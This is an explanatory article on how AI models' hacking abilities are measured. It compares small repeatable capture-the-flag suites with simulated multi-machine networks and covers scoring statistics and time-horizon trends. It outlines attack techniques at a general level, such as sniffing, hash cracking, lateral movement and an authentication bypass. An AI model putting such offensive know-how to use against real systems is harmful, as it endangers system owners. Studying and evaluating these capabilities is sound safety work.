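# Repeatable test cases or realistic targets: measuring the hacking ability of AI models

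## What a hacking test measures and why two aims of test design conflict

AI companies, government institutes and university groups test how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that finds a flaw in a web server can help the server's owner or a thief, so the people who decide whether to release a model want to know how skilled it is. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Test scores that are too high or too low would mislead the people making such decisions.

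Designers of these tests want repeatable results, so that they can compare one model with another and this year's models with last year's. They also want the tests to resemble real attacks. These two aims conflict, which causes much of the disagreement about how to measure hacking ability. Most of the vocabulary comes from human security work, which predates these tests.

### Penetration tests, vulnerabilities and flags

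In a penetration test, an organisation invites security specialists to attack its systems so that it can repair the weak points they find. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the testers agree on rules and goals with the organisation's management. In discovery, they collect information about the machines and services on the network and compare it with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they have identified. A successful attack often gives them only a little more access to the network or knowledge of it, and they return to discovery from their new position. According to the handbook, in most penetration tests the testers look for combinations of weaknesses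 that give more access than any single weakness would.

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that an attacker can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The CVE Program is an international catalogue of such flaws. NIST notes that it began in 1999 and that the MITRE corporation maintains it with sponsorship from the US government. Each entry has a unique number, the CVE ID, so that different organisations can refer to the same flaw. Researchers who build tests can also use the number to tell others which vulnerable software to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability still unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it, so it has no CVE entry. An exploit is a program, script or technique that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability. Attackers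 can also take advantage of misconfigured settings, especially insecure defaults, which NIST lists among the weaknesses that penetration testers commonly exploit.

Trainee hackers practise on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The author of a task builds a vulnerable system and hides a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. Submitting the correct flag solves the task. In the most common type of CTF contest, called Jeopardy-style, each task is independent of the others. In attack-and-defence contests, teams protect their own networks while attacking other teams', which is more realistic but much harder to organise.

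Professional work takes longer and covers more than a CTF task. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve security professionals, mostly from Central Europe. A penetration test of a single application took one or two people five to ten days. A test of a company's internal network, which starts from the assumption that the attacker is already inside, took seven to ten days. Red-team exercises, in which three or four people attack covertly, lasted thirty days or more. The interviewees valued CTF tasks and reported that skills carried over in both directions between contests and paid work. But they described the tasks as narrowly aimed at one vulnerability, and specialists in industrial control systems found them shallow.

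### How an agent takes a test

A language model only reads and writes text, so a tester has to connect it to a program that can run commands. Usually, the program sends the model a goal, and the model replies with a command, such as one to scan a machine for open services. The program runs the command and returns the output, the model writes its next command, and the cycle repeats. A model connected to tools in this way is called an agent, and one complete attempt at a test is called a run.

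*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) surveyed studies that gave agents different kinds of access to their targets. In some, the agent had a command line on the target machine and had to turn an ordinary user account into an administrator's. More often, it received the network address of one other machine. A few agents faced a whole network. The target normally runs inside containers or virtual machines, which are software enclosures meant to keep the attack away from everything else. Using containers limits what a test can include, because they in effect rule out Windows targets and cannot safely hold flaws in the core of an operating system.

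Setting all this up takes a lot of repetitive programming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, released a free toolkit called *Inspect Cyber* to reduce this work. A test author describes the test in one configuration file and its infrastructure in another, and can check that the task is solvable before any model attempts it. AISI has used the toolkit for CTF tasks and for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines built for practising or testing attacks.

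A run ends when the agent succeeds or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The simplest score is pass or fail, averaged over several runs because a model's output varies between attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported both this score and a finer one. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level CTF tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs and with a budget of up to 50 million tokens. On a range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network whose attack has 32 steps, AISI also counted how many steps each run completed. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so a pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished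 it from a model that could not complete the first step.

### What test designers want from a test case

In slides on their survey, Happe and Cito describe a benchmark as a set of test cases that are "atomic, deterministic and reproducible". These three properties are easy to confuse.

An atomic test case checks one skill or one vulnerability, and the tester can score it separately. A major advantage is that a failure points to that particular skill or vulnerability.

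A deterministic test case always responds the same way to the same action, so an exploit that works once will work again. "Deterministic" describes only the target, since the model will usually act differently from one run to the next.

A reproducible test case gives stable results when the same people, or other people, run it again. If a model's behaviour varies between runs, the stable result has to be its success rate, which takes more than a few runs to measure. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, more than a third of five-run batches will contain either at most one success or at least four. A deterministic target removes one source of variation but not the model's own. Other people also need to be able to rebuild the target, which depends on what its authors publish.

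A test can have all three properties and still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. An ability such as mathematical reasoning or hacking can't be measured directly, as height can, so it has to be inferred from performance on tasks that someone chose. For hacking tests, Happe and Cito take construct validity to mean how closely a benchmark approximates the work and difficulties of real security practitioners.

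Weak validity is also common in benchmarks outside security. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. They recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately and keeping unrelated difficulties out of the score, which favours something like atomic tests. But they also recommend that the tasks, taken together, represent the whole ability. A hacking benchmark can follow the first two recommendations fully and still fail badly on the third, because part of the ability lies in joining the steps together.

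Each of these properties is desirable on its own, but designing a test to have them all produces a target that behaves unlike the systems an attacker would meet. To make a test atomic, its author splits an attack into single steps, which removes any need for the agent to plan. To make it deterministic, the author picks exploits that always work, though real ones often do not. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit that succeeds only some of the time and can crash the target machine. To make results reproducible, the author usually leaves out the users, background activity and defenders of a working network.

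Realism also makes a model's hacking ability harder to measure, as the same research group found. In an early experiment, Happe and Cito let models attack a ready-made training machine that had several vulnerabilities, as a real machine might. The models kept taking the same easy route, so the results showed little about the other vulnerabilities. For later work, the group built a separate virtual machine for each class of vulnerability. Happe and Cito then used a simulated company network of five Windows servers and thirty user accounts. The network had dozens of possible attack paths and no authoritative list of them, so they could count the machines and accounts an agent took over but not calculate what share of the vulnerabilities it had found.

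### One attack drawn two ways

Happe and Cito's slides illustrate the conflict with a three-step attack on a company network: network sniffing, hash cracking, and whatever attack comes next. Network sniffing means recording the traffic between other machines. When an employee's computer logs in to a server, that traffic can contain a hash, a scrambled value derived from the employee's password. Hash cracking means guessing passwords, scrambling each guess in the same way, and looking for a match. With the password, an attacker can log in as the employee and attack another machine.

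The slide shows the sequence twice. In the version labeled "reproducible", each step is separate and has its own model. In the "realistic" version, one model handles the entire sequence on a network with a client and a server.

An author who wants a reproducible test might write three small tasks. For sniffing, the agent gets a file of recorded traffic and has to find the hash in it. For cracking, it gets a hash of a password that the author took from a common word list. For the next attack, it gets a working username and password and has to fetch a flag from another machine. If a model passes the cracking task but fails on the traffic file, the author knows which skill is weak. Because every task has a fixed starting point and an answer that a script can check, the author can repeat the measurement on a new model next year.

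In the continuous version, the agent starts with a connection to the network and a goal, and it isn't told to listen to the network. It can capture a password hash only if an employee logs in while it is recording. Even then, the password may be too long to guess, and the agent has to judge how many hours to spend on it before trying something else. A recovered password may open ten machines or none. All of this may vary from one run to the next. An agent that never obtains a hash also never gets to try cracking one, so its score of zero leaves its cracking ability unknown.

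Testing the steps separately makes some less realistic than others. Attackers can crack hashes on their own computers, and NIST notes that this has little or no effect on the target network, so a hash in a file reproduces that step fairly well. Sniffing depends on what other people on the network are doing and where the attacker chooses to listen, and a recorded file removes both. Separate tests also leave out all the decisions that lead from one step to the next.

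A tester also cannot recover the missing information by multiplying scores. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of the three tasks 80% of the time. If the steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, the full attack would succeed in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of attempts. On a real network the agent may get a second try or find another way in, which raises the figure. But it also has to discover the route, which the separate tasks had already laid out, and that could lower the figure considerably. The tester cannot tell from the three scores which effect is larger.

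### What researchers had built by May 2025

Happe and Cito's survey covers nineteen papers from 2023 to May 2025, each of which presented an attack agent built on a language model and tested it on a documented set of targets, or testbed. Two of the papers shared a testbed, so there were eighteen in total. Each testbed had between one and 200 tasks, with a median of 15.

In sixteen of the eighteen testbeds, the agent attacked a single machine. One of the sixteen contained a network, but each of its test cases targeted an individual system. All the benchmarks were Jeopardy-style, with no opponent responding to the attack. Every paper reported a binary success score. Six testbeds also tracked sub-tasks, but they used different definitions of a sub-task. Without such tracking, a tester cannot distinguish an agent that found the vulnerability but failed to exploit it from one that found nothing.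 Tracking is difficult, however, when several routes lead to the same goal.

The choice of tasks also raised doubts. Benchmarks built from CTF contests often include cryptography puzzles, forensics and the analysis of compiled programs. These are all part of security, but penetration testers spend more of their time on misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities, and forensics usually falls to other staff. Few tests started inside a company network and required the model to chain small weaknesses together, as professional testers routinely do.

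Simple tests had not always been repeatable, either. Thirteen of the testbeds had been released. For a few of the others, the papers gave only rough categories of attack, which is too little information to rebuild the targets. Commercial training platforms do not generally publish build instructions and do not promise to keep software versions fixed. The papers that stated a number of runs used one to six per model, with a median of five. The coin-toss arithmetic above suggests that this is a weak basis for comparing two agents of similar strength.

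These figures cover academic work up to May 2025 and are now dated. Most of the papers tested models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, and only two included a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before it answers. The selection also excluded evaluations without a published attack agent, so the figures reveal little about testing inside AI companies. Evaluators have since built much larger targets. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presented an open set of ranges that combine attacks on web applications with movement through company-like networks, as a way to observe attack capabilities under realistic and reproducible conditions. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted path, meaning that its builders had not deliberately left open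 a route to the goal. The bias towards single machines has weakened, but the conflict that produced it remains, because larger and less scripted targets are also harder to score and to repeat.

### An older problem and four responses to it

Security researchers faced this conflict well before language models could carry out attacks. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World*, on using machine learning to detect attacks in network traffic. Happe and Cito draw on it to argue that synthetic test environments can give researchers an oversimplified picture of how adversaries behave, because such environments typically miss the changing and intricate behaviour of real systems and networks.

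Sommer and Paxson were concerned with defence. A synthetic test of a detector relies on the testers' idea of an attacker, just as a synthetic test of an attacking agent relies on their idea of a victim. In both cases, a high score shows that the software can handle the situations the testers thought to include. Repeating the test does not show how it would handle the ones they left out. However, a detector has to pick out rare attacks from a mass of innocent traffic, while an attacking agent may need only one way in. A simplified environment could therefore mislead testers by different amounts, or even in different directions, in the two fields.

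Evaluators disagree about which tests to rely on and what the scores show. Some hold that small, repeatable test cases should remain the basis of measurement because only they allow clean comparisons and show which skill a model lacks. Others would rely mainly on simulated networks, arguing that an attack is a chain of dependent steps and that a test without the chain leaves out most of the difficulty. Advocates of testing on real software and live organisations object that any purpose-built target reflects its builders' assumptions. Sceptics argue that no capability score measures risk, however realistic the test, because harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what defences the target has.

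Many evaluators combine these views. AISI runs CTF tasks alongside its ranges. It cautions that the ranges it used in April 2026 lacked active defenders, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI tested Astra with public and private automated benchmarks and with expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

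## The case for small, repeatable test cases

Researchers who build small tests argue that people can compare and check the scores. They seldom claim that the tests resemble a complete attack. When two models attempt the same hundred tasks from the same starting state, and a program marks the answers, nobody's opinion of the models affects the result. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, lists such well-defined measures of success among its design principles, along with challenges that have not leaked into training data and coverage of many skills.

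Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Cybench* that AISI and OpenAI had both tested models on CTF tasks but hadn't released the tasks, so nobody else could run the same evaluations. They released the *Cybench* tasks and code, although attackers could use them too. They argued that governments need evidence from such evaluations to regulate well, and that in research "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility".

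### One weakness per machine

Testers can't measure some skills without isolating them. Suppose a machine has ten weaknesses and the agent's goal is to become its administrator. The run ends as soon as the agent exploits one weakness, so an agent that can exploit only the easiest gets the same full score as one that can exploit all ten. Repeating the run does not help if the agent takes the same route each time, and Happe and Cito found that models did this on a ready-made training machine.

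For *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) built twelve virtual machines, each secure except for a single weakness. Every run starts with a fresh Linux machine. A script adds the weakness, such as an administrator's password left in a text file, and creates an ordinary user account for the agent. In the basic setup, the agent has up to 60 steps to gain administrator rights. The benchmark program then destroys the machine, so that no changes carry over to the next run.

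GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model they tried, broke into 33% to 83% of the twelve machines, depending on how the researchers set up the agent. A professional with seven years' experience, spending about five minutes on each machine, broke into nine, or 75%. Of two conventional automated tools, one broke into one machine and the other into two.

Because the researchers knew the one weakness on each machine, they could also investigate why an agent failed. In some runs they gave the model a one-line hint about the kind of weakness, such as that the administrator might be reusing a password. In one setup, the hint raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 33% to 66%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look. The models also struggled with attacks that took several steps, particularly when timing mattered. On a machine with ten weaknesses, an agent could have avoided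 those attacks, and the researchers might never have noticed that it struggled with them.

The design also has drawbacks. Happe and colleagues left out exploits against the core of the operating system, partly because these are often unstable. This made the test easier to repeat but less like real work. The scores are also coarse because there were only twelve machines. The professional's 75% and GPT-4-Turbo's best result of 83% differ by one machine.

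### How three suites work

A suite is a larger collection of such tasks. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four CTF contests held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, the analysis of compiled programs, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. Each has a written goal, a set of starting files and a program that checks the answer. In one task, the agent has to get past a website's one-time password. It receives the site's source code, which reveals a login and contains a programming error that lets a visitor skip that step. The agent's copy of the code contains only a dummy flag. The real flag is on a separate server, so the agent must carry out the attack to get it. The agent scores 1 if it submits the real flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise.

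Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They also wrote a solution script for every task, which they run automatically to confirm that the task still works, because many contest tasks in circulation cannot be built or solved. An optional guided mode gives partial credit for intermediate steps.

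*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger suite built from flaws in real software. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. The agent receives a program's source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it.

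A checking program scores the attempt, so no human has to judge the result. It runs the agent's input on two versions of the software, one from just before the repair and one from just after. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that crash the software when it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it should not. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired version does not. A crash in both suggests that the agent triggered a different flaw.

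Wang and colleagues can also vary how much the agent is told, across four levels that range from the code alone to the code plus a description of the flaw, the location of the crash and the repair. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9% with the description. Comparing levels in this way lets a tester partly separate finding a flaw from triggering one. A full run cost about $3,000 in 2025, or roughly $2 per vulnerability, and testers can spend less by running a random subset of 300. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 920 vulnerabilities, with tasks that run from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

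AISI's suite is less open because the institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that by mid-2026 the suite contained 96 narrow tasks, grouped into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. The lowest tier needs a technical background but little security experience. The apprentice tier corresponds to one to three years in security, the practitioner tier to three to ten, and the expert tier to more than ten.

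To compare models with older ones, AISI uses a fixed subset of 70 tasks, with 18, 25, 19 and 8 from the four tiers. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Using the subset, AISI could compare GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models tested months earlier. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of February 2026 on all four tiers.

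The tiers also make progress easy to follow. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the success rate on apprentice tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks.

### How precise a score is

The number of tasks matters because a suite is a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of tasks that its author might have used. The score then has a standard error, which measures how far it is likely to be from the score the model would get on the whole population. For n independent pass-or-fail tasks, each attempted once, with a share p solved, the formula is

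standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model solves 70% of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 61% to 79%.

In Cybench's original single-attempt results from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 17.5% and GPT-4o second with 12.5%. On 40 tasks, that is seven solved against five. The formula gives standard errors of about 6 and 5 points, so the order could easily have been luck. On CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities, a score near 18% has a standard error of only 1 point.

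That last figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that tasks are independent and many of CyberGym's vulnerabilities come from the same projects. Miller found that accounting for similar dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test where many questions share a passage.

Fixed tasks also make comparisons between models more precise. Models tend to fail the same tasks, so part of the luck in choosing tasks affects both scores equally and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. If two models each attempt a different set of 100 tasks and solve about 70% of them, their scores must differ by about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If they attempt the same 100 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a difference of about 9 points is enough.

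Testers in the wider field often skip these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for them, re-analysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

A tester might hope to gain precision by running a few tasks many times. This works only up to a point, because the error has two sources. One is the choice of tasks, and the other is the variation between a model's attempts at the same task. With K runs of each task, Miller's formula for the variance, the square of the standard error, becomes

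variance = (V_tasks + V_runs/K)/n.

Here V_tasks measures how much the model's true success rate differs from task to task, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between attempts at one task. More runs reduce only the second term. In an example of Miller's, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. A tester who can afford 100 runs under those conditions could spend them in several ways:

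| Different tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 5.8 points |
| 25 | 4 | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 29.2 points |

A hundred runs of one task measure the model's success rate on that task well but give little idea of how it would do on other tasks. Repeats are still useful when the tester has no more tasks to add. Running each of the 100 tasks four times would lower the error from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

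The need for many independent results is a strong argument for small tests over simulated networks, because the steps of an attack on one network depend on each other. Networks also cost more to run. At AISI, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, while narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved reliably cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6. Ten attempts at one network therefore cost about as much as 56 narrow tasks. AISI has so few simulated networks that it treats comparisons from them as weaker evidence than comparisons from its narrow tasks.

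### From task scores to time horizons

A success rate of 60% means little to someone who does not know the tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed a way to express the results of a suite of tasks as a length of time. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an early application to hacking, summarises the procedure. The tester estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

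A common choice for the curve is

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^a),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A tester who wants more reliability can read off the time at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter. If a equals 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% threshold and the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI had timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

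Testers can then plot the horizons of successive leading models and estimate how quickly they grow. AISI's first public analysis showed the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 the institute put the doubling time at eight months for both thresholds. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. This raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

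Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The early application described above had found about five months. Its author later acknowledged, in *extending cyber task horizons (2025)*, that each model had made only one attempt per task, that the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and that all the longer tasks came from CTF contests. The agreement between these results makes it less likely that the trend comes from the quirks of one suite, though self-contained tasks could still share a bias.

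AISI's suite then proved too easy to measure Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so for five, and for all six once AISI lifted the token limit. The fitted curve gives a reliable horizon only if the model starts to fail as tasks get longer. When the model hardly ever fails, a horizon of twenty hours fits the data about as well as one of two hundred. AISI could tell that both models had substantially exceeded the earlier trend, but not whether a new, faster trend had begun.

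The token limit eases this problem, since without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons at all. Horizons measured under the limit can still be compared across models, but they understate what the models can do, because AISI's range experiments allow up to 100 million tokens and performance was probably still improving at that point. Defenders should therefore treat these horizons as low estimates of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

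Newer models can solve nearly all of the tasks in other small tests too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges in the company's Atomic suite at least once. Test builders can write harder tasks, but longer ones are slow to calibrate, because an expert has to work for twelve hours to time a twelve-hour task. AISI had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

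### Are these toy problems?

Some researchers dismiss small test cases as toys. Happe and Cito trace the term to Fang and colleagues, who applied it to existing benchmarks without defining it and then built their own suites from published CVEs. These suites differ less from other benchmarks than the label suggests, because Cybench also includes tasks based on CVEs. CyberGym's programs have a median of 387,491 lines of code, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. The team also found 34 zero-days while running the benchmark and a follow-up search on current software. However, CyberGym's agents have to crash a program, not take control of it, so they can succeed without being able to break in. Nearly all the flaws are memory errors in programs written in C or C++.

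Happe and colleagues defend small tasks on the grounds that penetration testers mostly look for known vulnerabilities and insecure settings. Professionals they had interviewed said they never search for zero-days when attacking a company network, because they don't have the time. Noticing that an administrator has reused a password is a normal part of the job, though it may look trivial as a puzzle. This defence applies well to the twelve Linux machines but much less well to a contest puzzle about an obscure cipher.

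Small tasks were especially informative while models were weak. In 2024, no model in Zhang and colleagues' unguided tests solved a Cybench task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. An agent that cannot complete a step even when the test's author has prepared everything for it is unlikely to complete that step in the middle of a long attack. Failure on small tasks was therefore evidence that models would also fail at longer attacks that required the same skills.

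Testers had to make sure that failures reflected a lack of hacking ability. OpenAI's o4-mini scored poorly on CyberGym partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Two Claude models refused some Cybench tasks on ethical grounds.

Success on small tasks is harder to interpret because those tasks leave out the planning. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* treats solving isolated tasks and sustaining a complete intrusion as different capabilities. A suite that the best models have nearly finished can still rank weaker and cheaper ones, as one did when AISI tested downloadable models in 2026. To rank the best models, evaluators need a test that some of them still fail.

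## The case for simulated networks

In early 2026, simulated networks could still separate the best models. No model finished the attack on AISI's range The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. But the people who build ranges would want them even if small tests could still separate the best models. They argue that a model's scores on the separate steps of an attack leave out part of what an attacker has to do.

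Much of what single-machine tests miss happens after the break-in. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* that existing evaluations often do not cover the connected chains of steps that real attackers follow. They cite industry figures showing that the median intruder in 2024 spent 11 days inside a network before anyone noticed. A 2016 study found that attackers spent about 80% of their working time on lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others on the same network. That figure is old and describes human attackers, but an agent tested on a single machine cannot do any lateral movement.

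### Four features of a messy network

Happe and Cito identify four features of real networks that test authors tend to remove when they write atomic test cases.

Real attacks consist of steps that depend on each other, often with several routes to the same place. For example, an attacker may need an employee's account before trying anything on the payroll server, because only that account can log in there. Happe and Cito describe a penetration test as a graph. Each point is a state the attacker has reached, such as control of a machine, and each line is a step from one state to another. Some states require several earlier steps to succeed, while others can be reached by any one of two or three steps, so an attacker who fails at one can try another. An atomic test covers only one step, so it shows whether the agent can take that step, but not whether the agent would have chosen it or what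 it would do if the step failed.

Many exploits work only some of the time, and a failed attempt can have side effects, such as crashing the machine. Suppose an exploit takes over a server on 30% of tries, crashes it on 20%, and does nothing on the rest. A test that allows one try will record a success rate of 30%. A test that restores the server after each failure and allows ten tries will record about 97%. On a network where a crashed server stays down, an agent that keeps trying will succeed in 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, of attacks. In the other 40%, it loses the server and any part of the network it could reach only from there. The test that restores the server therefore rewards an agent for retrying without thought, when a careful attacker might have looked for a safer way in.

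The last feature is background activity. For example, a backup program might log in to a file server with an administrator's account at two o'clock every morning. An attacker who already controls the file server may be able to capture that login, but only as it happens. A small test would probably have the administrator's password in a file instead, where the agent could find it at once. The test would then not show whether the agent would have thought to wait for the login.

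Leaving these features out can make a test harder or easier, because spare routes and careless users help an attacker, while dependent steps and crashes hinder one. Happe and Cito recommend that test authors include such features, with chains of steps modelled on common attacks.

### How AISI came to build ranges

AISI started with small tests because its staff often have only a short time with a new model before release, and because a program can grade CTF tasks. The institute commissioned its own tasks in 2023 and later adapted public ones, which came with records of how long human contestants had taken. By February 2025 it was putting most of this effort into ranges instead. Ghanem (2025), a researcher at the institute, explained the change in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

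Nearly all the CTF tasks ran on Linux servers, though company networks rely heavily on Windows. Scoring depended only on finding a string, not on whether the attacker could get stolen data out or make a machine do something. The network was usually a handful of containers that could all reach each other, so one quick scan revealed all of it. The tasks had few false leads and hardly any monitoring software. Contest authors also avoid long, dull searches because players would hate them, but Ghanem suspected that models and people differed at this dull work in ways worth measuring.

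Ghanem did not think these faults were inherent in CTF tasks. An author could add a false lead or a monitoring program to an existing task. The faults persist because most tasks come from contests or imitate those that do, and AISI decided it was better to build from scratch.

AISI bases each range on a kind of system whose security it worries about. Firewalls divide the network, so the agent has to take over one machine before it can reach the next. The machines run different operating systems. The designers scatter information across the network. For example, a document on one machine may describe how another part is built, and an agent that skips it may get stuck later. Monitoring tools record whether the attack would have raised an alarm. In an industrial range, the designers can score effects such as interference with a simulated controller. To get this much control, AISI runs virtual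 machines on its own powerful servers instead of using containers.

The agent starts inside the network because, Ghanem said, attackers have many ways to get that far and the institute wanted to see what an agent would do next. The ranges therefore do not test whether a model can trick an employee into giving away a password. When AISI reported on the first ranges in April 2026, they lacked the planned defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off an alert.

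### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI described its first two ranges in March 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover. According to The Decoder, the network has around twenty machines in four separate sections. The agent starts without passwords and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move through the sections until it reaches a protected database. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, a computer network that runs physical equipment. Its attack has only seven steps, but it was harder for models.

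For the March paper, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours to complete the 22 steps of the best run, out of 14 hours for the whole attack. The run covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, because the later steps take longer. An average step count therefore overstates how close an unfinished attack is to completion.

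In April, with up to 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, which matched the best single run from a month earlier. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range. Advocates of small tests could fairly cite this result in support of their complaint about long ones, since an early obstacle left the model's skill at the later steps untested.

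Several different counts for these ranges are in circulation:

| Published | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |

The two results for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. After its first report, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a copy saved later in training), which was the first model to finish both ranges. News reports from the spring, such as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), compared GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 with the earlier version's 3 of 10. AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 without mentioning the earlier figure or explaining the change. One extra success in ten runs means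 very little. Even Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because two equally able models given ten runs each would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved.

AISI's estimates of how long a human would need also differ. The March paper gives 14 hours for the whole of The Last Ones. The April post refers readers to that paper for details of the range but gives 20 hours, without explaining the increase. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI post, repeats the 20-hour figure, so that appears to be the current estimate. The 6 hours for the first 22 steps belong with the older total, so dividing 6 by 20 would mix two estimates. The later post also reports that no model finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens, so failure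 on a smaller budget is weak evidence that a model could not finish with a larger one.

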